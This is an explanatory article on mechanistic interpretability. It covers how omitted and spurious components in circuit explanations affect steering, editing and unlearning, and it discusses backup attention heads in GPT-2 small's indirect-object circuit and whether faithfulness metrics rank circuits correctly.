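# Which Errors in Interpretability Explanations Damage Interventions on Model Behavior

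## Omitted and spurious components, and the metrics meant to catch them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behavior. A large language model uses many thousands of these parts to compute each next word, and an interpretability explanation claims that a few of them produce a particular behavior. Someone who knows which parts hold an outdated fact or a dangerous skill can try to change those parts and leave the rest of the network as it was. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organizes its survey of more than 200 papers around this sequence, in which researchers first locate the responsible parts and then intervene on them.

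An explanation can omit components that matter or include components that don't. Either error carries over into the intervention, because the explanation determines which components the intervention changes. Omitting components may leave the behavior intact, while including spurious ones may damage something else. The two errors don't necessarily do equal harm, and their relative harm may well depend on the kind of intervention.

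### Network parts and the three interventions

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer adds to these vectors, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Attention heads add information copied from other positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, made up of many neurons, works on each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given text, and its weights are the fixed numbers it learned in training. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

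A component is any part of a network that an explanation can name, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, a connection or a single weight. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that researchers propose as the part of the network that produces a behavior. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept. Researchers began using features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. To find features, they usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The difference between the original activations and this sum is the reconstruction error. An explanation that consists only of features omits whatever the model computes with that error.

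The standard test of a component is ablation, which means replacing its output with something uninformative to see what the model can still do. The simplest replacement is zero, but later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant, which zero also removes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the small model GPT-2 picks the right name to end a sentence. They found zero ablation noisy and instead used the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes only the information that varies across those prompts. If every prompt has a person's name in the same place, the information that a name is there survives the ablation. A third option, resampling, substitutes the component's output on another prompt.

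Steering, editing and unlearning each need something different from an explanation. Steering needs a direction, which it adds to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. Editing needs a location in the weights, where it rewrites them to change one stored fact, such as the city a landmark is in. Unlearning tries to remove a body of knowledge or a capability, and its targeted versions change only the weights that the explanation identifies. Localization means identifying the components or weights responsible for a piece of knowledge or a behavior.

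In unlearning, the forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model should behave as before. Resurfacing is the return of supposedly removed knowledge after further training or under different prompts. When experimenters know which weights store the target, they can compute localization precision, the extent to which an intervention's weight changes fall on those weights. For all three interventions, collateral damage is unwanted change in behaviors the intervention wasn't meant to affect.

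Steering might work with an explanation that omits most of the mechanism, because it needs only one direction that moves the output far enough. Removal may tolerate fewer omissions, since it has to deal with every route that can still produce the behavior. This is a guess from the definitions, and steering can also fail in other ways. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to cases where a simple classifier detects a concept from the activations with high accuracy, yet pushing the activations along the same direction does not reliably change the behavior.

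### Two errors in a small invented model

An explanation has an omission error if it leaves out a component that the behavior depends on, and an inclusion error if it contains a spurious component, meaning one that the behavior does not depend on.

In a hypothetical model, components A, B, C and D add 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 to a behavior, which appears whenever the total exceeds 2. The total in the intact model is 7. A fifth component, E, adds nothing to this behavior but adds 3 to another task.

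Suppose an explanation names the circuit {A, B} and wrongly omits C and D. Ablating A and B leaves a total of 1, which is below the threshold, so the behavior disappears despite the omissions. A more cautious explanation might name all five components, wrongly including E. Ablating all five also removes the behavior, but it lowers performance on the other task by 3. For removing the behavior, the list with two omission errors is therefore better than the list with one inclusion error.

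*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into two scores. "Kill" is the loss of the target behavior from ablating only the circuit, divided by the loss from ablating every candidate component. "Net" is kill minus the average damage that ablating the circuit does to other tasks. The circuit {A, B} has a kill and a net of 6/7. The list of five components has a kill of 1 and, if the other task depends on E alone, a net of 0.

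The same researchers found the pattern in real models. On Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, one widely used gradient-based method for ranking attention heads matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks. But its net score was negative on three, meaning the damage elsewhere outweighed the effect on the target. The method repeatedly ranked the same heads near the top for different tasks.

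We would expect that recurrence from shared components, which serve other behaviors as well as the target. Suppose B also adds 2 to a third task. An explanation that names B is still correct, but ablating B lowers the third task by 2. This damage looks the same as the damage from E. However, E can be dropped from the ablation list without weakening the intervention, whereas dropping B means ablating only A, which leaves a total of 3, and the behavior survives. Collateral damage alone therefore doesn't establish that an explanation has an inclusion error.

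### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full model, Q the circuit, K a set of ablated components, and F the average score for the behavior over many prompts. F(Q) is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated. The sign ∖ means "without".

**Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(Q)| should be small. The circuit alone should perform about as well as the whole model.

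A complete circuit Q should still behave like the model M after the same parts of the circuit are removed from both, so |F(Q∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of Q.

**Minimality** requires every component in the circuit Q to make a difference in at least some condition. For each component v, there should be some set K, drawn from the rest of Q, for which |F(Q∖(K∪{v})) − F(Q∖K)| is large.

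For the circuit {A, B}, F(M) is 7 and F(Q) is 6, so the faithfulness gap is 1, or 6/7 when faithfulness is expressed as the ratio F(Q)/F(M). Adding E to the circuit leaves F(Q) at 6, so faithfulness does not penalize an inclusion error that is harmless to the target. Minimality does penalize it, because removing E changes the score by 0, while removing A changes it by 4 and removing B by 2, regardless of what else the tester ablates first.

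The three formulas cover only the target task. E fails because it doesn't help with that task, and it would also fail if it had no effect on any task. The shared version of B easily passes all three tests. A circuit can therefore be faithful, complete and minimal and still be a poor guide to which components are safe to change.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies these criteria to how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. In that study, a set of 189 heads running alone outperformed the intact model. Wang and colleagues' formula counts this overshoot as a fault because it takes the absolute difference between the two scores. Overshoot can happen when the ablated components include some that suppress the behavior, and an explanation that omits those components leaves out part of what the model does.

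The meanings of these terms have also changed, which makes papers hard to compare. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), completeness is the share of performance that remains after ablating the entire circuit, so a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The circuit {A, B} would have faithfulness 6/7 and completeness 1/7. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise equates completeness with necessity, and it measures minimality as the fraction of the model's connections that the circuit contains. Smaller circuits score better on this measure, but it cannot show that E is the component to drop, because E and A each count as one.

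### A backup that is silent until something breaks

The invented model can also include a backup component, G, which contributes nothing while A is working but adds 4 once A is removed. A network with a backup component is redundant, meaning it has more than one way to reach the same behavior.

| Components ablated | Total left without G in the model | Total left with G in the model | Loss on the other task |
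|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| A, B, G | does not apply | 1 | 0 |

Ablating {A, B} now leaves 5, well above the threshold, so the behavior survives. The same incomplete circuit that was enough for removal before is no longer enough. Adding the wrong components to the list doesn't help either. Ablating A, B, C, D and E still leaves 4 from G, which fails to remove the behavior, and the other task loses 3.

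Completeness detects the omission of G, but faithfulness doesn't, because it is measured with A present, when G is inactive. The faithfulness ratio is therefore 6/7 whether or not the model contains G. With A removed from both, the circuit has only B and scores 2, while the full model scores 7 with G and 3 without it, so the gap is 5 instead of 1. The newer definition of completeness ablates the whole circuit, which leaves 5/7 of the model's original score with G and 1/7 without it.

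The requirement "for every subset" is hard to check because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and nobody tests them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and a greedy search that adds heads one by one to widen the gap. Random subsets are poor at detecting backups. If a backup stays inactive until five particular components are all removed, only one random subset in 32 contains all five.

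Whether G passes a minimality test depends on the version of minimality used. In Wang and colleagues' version, the tester may ablate A first. G then makes a difference of 4, so it passes as part of the circuit {A, B, G}. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four other notions. The weakest requires only that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. Local minimality requires that removing any single component have this effect, and subset minimality requires the same for any group of components. Cardinal minimality requires that no faithful circuit be smaller.

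{A, B, G} fails the local standard because it still scores 6 without G, and also without A, since G compensates for A's absence. If a score of 6 counts as faithful, {A, B} and {B, G} both pass, even though {A, B, G} is the only one of the three sets whose ablation removes the behavior. A researcher who prunes a circuit as far as faithfulness allows will tend to prune the backups.

### Why testing components one at a time misses causes

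In the second row of the table, ablating A alone changes nothing because G replaces it exactly. Single ablation therefore ranks B first (2), then C and D (0.5 each), then A, G and E (0). A is the strongest component in the model, but it gets the same score as the spurious one.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to ablation studies' reliance on the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalized. On this theory, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks shatter it at once. The bottle would still have broken if either rock alone were removed, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. This is called overdetermination. In preemption, which is the case with A and G, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would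 have broken the bottle a moment later.

Mueller considers preemption easier for a researcher to deal with than overdetermination, because the researcher can ablate the components already identified and look for new ones that begin to matter. With overdetermination, there may be no identified components to start from. Mueller's example is a pair of neurons that each push a third neuron's activation up to a ceiling. Removing either one alone barely lowers that activation, so a search with a minimum effect size discards both.

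Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter, even when the search space is very large, because the omissions may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, explanations will miss a whole class of them. This argument seems right when the goal is understanding. But Mueller concedes that someone editing or pruning a model, who only wants to know which components will affect performance, may do well enough with those that directly affect the output. Including everything that influences some intermediate step also brings in many components that the behavior does not need.

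Mueller acknowledges that the argument also had an empirical gap. By 2024, researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not true overdetermination. When one effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each can be measured.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that, in cases of preemption, a score based only on activations, derivatives of the output and single-ablation effects in the intact model cannot always tell a backup component from an irrelevant one. They construct a model with two components that match on all three measurements. Ablating either one alone has no effect, but after a primary set of components is removed, one of the two matters and the other does not. The theorem does not show how often such cases arise in trained networks.

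Their remedy is to measure each candidate's effect twice, once with the primary components in place and once without them, and to rank candidates by how much the effect grows. With A as the primary component, G's effect rises from 0 to 4, while B's stays at 2 and E's stays at 0. The number of measurements grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whereas a search over all subsets would double with each added candidate. But someone must first identify the primary components, and in the invented model, ablating components one at a time would not have found A.

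A different kind of test does find it. Start from a model with everything ablated and restore one component at a time. A brings back 4, and so does G. Mueller, following earlier work on patching methods, recommends using tests in both directions. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why the two disagree:

effect of removing a component = effect of restoring it alone + interaction with the rest of the model

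For A, the sum is 4 − 4 = 0, and the −4 is the kind of negative interaction that a backup produces. Restoring also misses some components. A component that only passes information to another one has no effect when restored alone, so a ranking by restoration will place it near the bottom.

How much this matters varies widely. In a test of subject–verb agreement on GPT-2 small, where the original and altered prompts differed by one word, the two rankings of attention heads agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.996). On a name-completion task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15. The interaction was practically zero throughout 99 of 129 small artificial transformers compiled from known programs as benchmarks, so a discovery method can do well on such benchmarks without being tested on the interaction.

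### How common backups are

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so trains it to work when parts are missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate even in language models trained without dropout, which is evidence against dropout being the only explanation. This kind of compensation is now called the "Hydra effect" or "self-repair".

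Not all circuits are redundant, though. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for backups of the circuits that distinguish living from lifeless things. In each of four models, the researchers removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran the same discovery method on what remained. The best circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.0004. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections, or one that only a different search objective would reveal, but there was evidently no compact substitute like G.

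Components that compensate for an ablation may already be active beforehand, rather than switching on in response. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that they act as counterweights all along. The researchers studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually weakened this core signal and measured how 81 other components responded. A component that switches on would stay flat and then jump, but the 68 that responded reliably did so in a nearly straight line. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the verdict less as the core signal weakened, and 16 moved with the core signal. These proportions hold only for the sample, which the researchers chose for writing words connected with truth and falsity.

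This distinction matters somewhat for omission. Ablating a counterweight in the intact model can strengthen the behavior. A search that keeps large effects of either sign can therefore find the counterweight, but one that keeps only supporting components will omit it. G has no such effect in the intact model for a search to detect.

In the invented model, C and D are weak when measured alone and are safe to omit, but G is not safe to omit, even though single ablation ranks it below both. Evidence from real cases is needed to tell which pattern trained networks follow. If they mostly resemble the version without G, explanations can be short, and the harm from interventions will come mainly from spurious and shared components. If they resemble the version with G, short explanations will fail at removal in particular, though steering might still work because it only has to push the total up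 or down by some amount.

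## The indirect-object circuit and its omitted attention heads

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found components in GPT-2 small that behave much like the backup G while tracing how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and already appears twice in the prompt.

They generated such prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. Over 100,000 prompts, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

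### The 26 heads

An attention head forms a vector called a query at the current position and compares it with a vector called a key at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more heavily the head weights that position when it copies information. One head can therefore change which positions a second head attends to by changing the second head's queries or keys.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal along one path at a time with its value on a prompt that had three unrelated names. They identified 26 heads that together find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

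| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the subject's name to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the subject's second mention to its first, and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal, relying on the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
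| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names to the output after ablation of the name movers |

The circuit's average margin was 0.46 below the model's when every other head was ablated, so it kept 87% of the performance. Each of the 26 heads changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value in some condition. The completeness results were worse. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps between circuit and model, but the greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

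Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it came closer to the model's average score than the fuller circuit did, with half as many heads. This is plausible because the backups add little while the name movers work, and leaving out the negative name movers removes heads that suppress the correct answer.

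### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating all three name movers at once, to check that they had not missed any copies. The margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search in the ablated model and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output, using a cutoff of 2%. Four of the eight behave like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the other two mostly track the subject.

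Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation in 2026 and found that the margin fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' direct contribution to the margin roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers ablated the name movers but held the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model, the margin dropped by a further 0.57. Ablating the three name movers to remove this behavior would therefore leave about nine-tenths of it in place. This is direct evidence that an omission error can defeat an intervention, at least one meant to remove a behavior.

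The backups are also hard to find in advance. If a researcher ranks heads by single ablation in the intact model, a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). The figure is 94% with Gong and colleagues' method, which measures each head before and after removing the name movers. When they added the eight heads ranked highest by this method to a circuit without backups, the completeness gap for ablating the name movers fell from 0.47 to 0.24. The gap was 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' documented circuit and 0.50 after adding random heads.

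They also ablated each set of eight heads together with the name movers and measured how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated text. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Predictions changed least for the heads their method selected (0.14), more for random heads (0.24), and most for heads chosen only because they had large effects in the damaged model (0.47).

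Backup heads taking over explains only part of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the signal in two of the name movers and measured ten later heads. Seven responded nearly linearly, and all seven were heads that oppose the name movers' signal. The steepest response, seven times that of the next head, came from a negative name mover. Two of the backups showed no measurable response. Much of the apparent repair in this circuit may come from opposing heads pushing back less as the signal weakens.

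Some self-repair needs no other head. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes the logits, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example from another small model, Pythia-160M, where setting a helpful head's output to zero could increase the margin. Rescaling does not explain most of the backups' growth in importance, though, since about 80% of that growth remained when Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed.

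### Correct circuits and mistaken models

By 2024, results suggested that the circuit's 26 heads performed better alone than they should. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a sentence so that both names appeared twice. This should defeat a procedure that discards repeated names, but the circuit's margin was 2.72, while the full model's fell to 2.12. With a third mention of the correct name, the circuit's margin was 3.17 and the model's was 1.23.

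In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two repeated names. In the circuit test, ablation cuts every route into the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the subject's second mention. The circuit then always suppresses the subject, and it gets the right answer because the ablation has removed the competing information.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether the same thing happens with the model's natural mistakes. They had the model and each circuit choose between the two names, then calculated two scores. Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit reproduces, and error agreement is the same measure for its wrong answers. GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 test prompts wrong. The researchers scored the circuits on all 884 and on a sample of 10,000 prompts that the model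 got right.

The tests covered the manual circuit and three automated methods. ACDC goes through connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. EAP-IG ranks connections by estimated effect, and Edge Pruning trains a gate on each connection.

| Circuit | Size | Correct agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation | Correct agreement, resampling | Error agreement, resampling |
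|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

There are only two candidate answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce the model's error gives the correct answer. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit was therefore right on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. Its faithfulness was 0.956, on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model.

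A score that pools all prompts hardly reflects this. A rule that always chose the correct name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of prompts and explain none of its mistakes. All three automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output distribution, whether its answer was right or wrong, but errors made up only 135 of the 13,000 prompts they searched on. A separate ACDC run that gave errors half the total weight raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

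The rarity of errors also doesn't fully explain why circuits tend to reproduce them less often than correct answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the prompts used for circuit discovery wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. The pattern reversed in at least one task, completing the documentation of Python functions, where the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers under mean ablation.

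### The search for the omitted heads

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find what the manual circuit lacked. They listed 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head's output at one kind of position, such as the final word or the first mention of the subject. Starting from the 26 heads, a greedy search repeatedly used gradients to pick out promising additions and then tested them singly, in pairs and in larger groups on 42,584 training prompts. It selected the group with the highest value of

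J = error agreement − 8 × max(0, loss of correct agreement − 0.005) − λ × number of additions

A loss of up to half a percentage point on correct answers therefore carried no penalty, and any loss beyond that was penalized at eight times its size. The constant λ set a small penalty for each addition. The search could also drop earlier additions that no longer helped. Using a separate set of validation prompts, the researchers pruned the result to the smallest extension they could find that kept at least 90% of the best gain. This extension had 63 additions.

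On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model answered incorrectly, the extension raised the circuit's agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement with the model's correct answers from 99.34% to 98.93%. The circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so its overall agreement with the model rose by only about 0.12 points. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would have had little reason to include any of the 63.

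Two controls make it unlikely that the gain came merely from a larger circuit or a general bias towards the subject. Random extensions of matching structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, and the median, 29.3%, represented only about a quarter of the gain. The researchers also added a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, tuned to eliminate as many correct answers as the extension did, and this reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

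The 63 added heads may not be the only set that works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that repeated searches on a copying task produced circuits with different connections that did the same computation. It also found that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections, as head-level tests like this one do, can make a circuit look much more accurate than keeping only the selected connections. The extension shows that the omitted heads contain enough information to reproduce most of the errors, but not that the model needs exactly these heads to make them.

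### Why a negligible head can decide an answer

Real heads contribute different amounts on different prompts, unlike the components of the invented model in the previous section. Suppose an omitted head lowers the margin by 3 on one prompt in a hundred and has no effect on the others. Ablating it changes the average margin by 0.03, which is less than 1% of 3.56 and below the cutoff that Wang and colleagues used for backups. But if the rest of the model produces a margin of 2 on a prompt where the head has its effect, the head lowers the margin to −1 and the model gives the wrong name.

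Mean ablation also makes such heads easy to miss because it averages over prompts that mention different objects, which removes whatever information a head carried about one particular object.

Zhang and colleagues traced an error on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The model wrongly answers "Courtney", while the 26-head circuit correctly answers "Sara". The restored heads bring in information from the context, including the object. This changes the signal that the S-inhibition heads pick up at Courtney's second mention, which changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend more to Courtney and copy the wrong name. The circuit already contained the heads that write the wrong answer and lacked only the inputs that misdirect them.

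The same route accounts for most of the 137 recovered errors. When the researchers inserted only the changed S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, 120 of the errors reappeared. Substituting "snack" for the object only in what the added heads read from the object's position restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers repeated this substitution with the S-inhibition outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads. The researchers did not establish which property of the object matters.

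Five heads in the first layer act through another route, the keys. They change how the model represents the correct name, so the name movers retrieve it less strongly and a negative name mover retrieves it more strongly. Restoring those keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Earlier work also suggests that how closely the circuit matches the model depends on the object in the prompt. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which the circuit's output differed most from the model's. The average KL divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. The worst cases often involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace), so they suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit are active on these prompts but dormant on most others. However, they resampled activations from prompts with different objects, so some of the divergence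 may come from the replacement values.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found an even sharper dependence in 300 prompts. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the prompts where the object was "the keys" and on 7.5% of the others. They let the model generate freely and counted any first word except the correct name as a failure. The model's overall accuracy of 79.7% is therefore not comparable with the 99% it reaches when it only has to choose between two names.

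### Small margins, ablation and sample size

Errors tend to be close calls, which any imperfect circuit might get wrong, but this explains little of the manual circuit's failure to reproduce them. Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers on which the model's preference was about equally strong. Under mean ablation, the circuit reproduced 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, so the pairing hardly narrowed the gap. The explanation is more plausible on other tasks. For Llama-3.1 8B on difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, below its 54.9% agreement on errors.

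The choice of ablation matters more. Resampling raised the manual circuit's error agreement from 15.2% to 40.6%, but the paired prompts suggest that it mostly made the circuit err more often, with little improvement in which prompts it got wrong. Under resampling, the circuit chose the subject on 40.0% of the paired errors and on 28.7% of the paired prompts that the model got right. That difference is about 11 points, compared with about 10 under mean ablation.

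Zhang and colleagues also tried replacement values trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. With these values, the manual circuit matched nearly all of the model's correct answers but only 10.0% of its errors. They had selected the extension under mean ablation, but it also helped under resampling, raising agreement with the model's errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and with its correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. The benefit of the added heads is therefore not just an artifact of replacing outputs with averages.

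The 225 errors in the final test are enough to establish that the gain is large. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 81% for the extended circuit, far above the original 14.2%. They are probably not fully independent, since all the prompts come from 15 templates and a limited list of objects, so the true uncertainty is larger. The extension's loss on correct answers is less certain than the gain. In another check on 5,200 new prompts, the loss was 0.85 points, about twice the original estimate and more than the half-point the researchers had meant to allow. The detailed tracing also covers only one circuit in one small model.

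### From explaining errors to repairing them

Zhang and colleagues measured how well circuits explain a model's errors. They swapped activations during individual runs to trace causes. They did not edit GPT-2 small to prevent these errors or check how such an edit would affect its other behaviors, so any conclusion about repair is an inference.

The original circuit seems a poor place to look for the fault. It answers "Sara", so nothing in it appears to need fixing. An engineer might still correct the error without finding the omitted heads, because the misleading signal passes through S-inhibition heads and name movers that the circuit includes. But those heads also produce the correct answer on about 99% of prompts, and changing them could easily introduce more errors than it corrects. Finding the omitted source of the signal might allow a narrower correction, if that source does not also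 serve other behaviors.

Finding something that accompanies an error also doesn't guarantee a repair. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's experiment, an automated labeler had described the SAE feature most strongly associated with failure as concerning cryptographic keys. The feature was active on almost no prompts except those with "the keys". When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed it at every position in those 45 prompts, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

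## Whether faithfulness scores pick the better circuit

Zhang and colleagues had to build an objective that rewarded agreement with the model's mistakes to find the heads missing from the indirect-object circuit. Researchers more often choose between circuits by their faithfulness scores. If a worse circuit can get the higher score, better search methods won't solve the problem, because researchers may find the better circuit and then discard it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often the worse of two circuits gets the higher score.

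### Rivals of equal size

They began with a reference circuit for each of 14 tasks. Four circuits came from earlier studies of trained language models and covered the indirect-object task, Greater-Than (completing the end year of a period so that it falls after the start year), Docstring (completing Python documentation) and Acronym. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to carry out known computations.

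The researchers made each rival by replacing k components of the reference with k components from outside it. They varied k from one component to 75% of the reference and generated up to 30 rivals for each value. Each rival therefore has k omission errors and k inclusion errors relative to the reference. All the circuits are the same size, so none can score higher simply by containing more of the model.

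Each circuit then received two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts. Faithfulness, F, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, so higher is better. The researchers computed it under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. The other score, Q, is the share of the model's answers that the circuit reproduces, always under resampling. (On Greater-Than, Q instead counts how often the circuit gives a valid year.) Misranking occurs when, for a better circuit B and a worse circuit W,

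Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

The table gives the share of rival pairs that faithfulness scores ranked in the wrong order. The numbers in parentheses are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in those pairs.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
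| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, choosing by faithfulness under zero ablation was slightly worse than choosing at random. The resampling results are much less worrying. The median loss was one percentage point, or three answers out of 300 on most of these tasks (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement values). Some of these reversals are probably sampling noise, but 333 of the 2,879 had losses of at least five points, which are harder to attribute to noise.

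On the indirect-object task under mean ablation, moderately damaged circuits outscored the reference far more often than slightly or badly damaged ones. Of 30 rivals with one swapped connection, 2 wrongly scored higher than the reference. With 5% of the connections swapped, 25 of 30 did, and with 50% swapped, none did.

Changing the formula didn't help much either. Across all 14 tasks under resampling, KL divergence misranked 3.7% of rival pairs, a score based on logit differences misranked 6.1%, and one based on probability differences 5.2%.

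### The choice of ablation

The circuits and their order by Q stayed the same across the three columns of the table, so the differences come from the ablation used to compute faithfulness. The replacement value is only one of the choices a tester makes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to ablate at every token or only some. Each of the published studies it compares differed from all the others on at least one of these choices.

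Even "resampling" can refer to different tests. Under resampling, Zhang and colleagues' version of the indirect-object circuit reproduced 91.2% of the model's correct answers, while Geng and colleagues' version agreed with the model on 99.0% of prompts. One team kept whole attention heads, the other kept selected connections, and they used different prompts.

### Choosing among discovered circuits

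Geng and colleagues also ran four automated methods (ACDC, EAP-IG, EAP and Edge-SP) 30 times per task, with different prompts each time. EAP is similar to EAP-IG but takes less compute, estimating each connection's effect from a single gradient. Edge-SP trains a mask over the connections. Under resampling on the four language-model tasks, faithfulness scores misranked 15.9% of circuit pairs from EAP, 24.4% from EAP-IG, 20.6% from ACDC and 13.2% from Edge-SP.

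These rates are higher than those for the edited circuits, but the average loss was only 0.9 to 2.0 points. That makes sense, because a good discovery method returns circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank. A researcher who picks among EAP-IG circuits by resampling faithfulness will often pick the wrong one but lose little, at least as measured by Q. Q pools all prompts, so it could still hide a large difference in error agreement. Zero ablation was riskier. It misranked 42.9% of Edge-SP pairs, with an average loss of 11.8 points.

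### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components may run under conditions that never arise in the intact model. The circuit that performs better under those conditions may not be the one that better matches the model. For example, the indirect-object circuit discussed earlier outperformed GPT-2 small on prompts that repeated both names, because ablation had removed the competing information.

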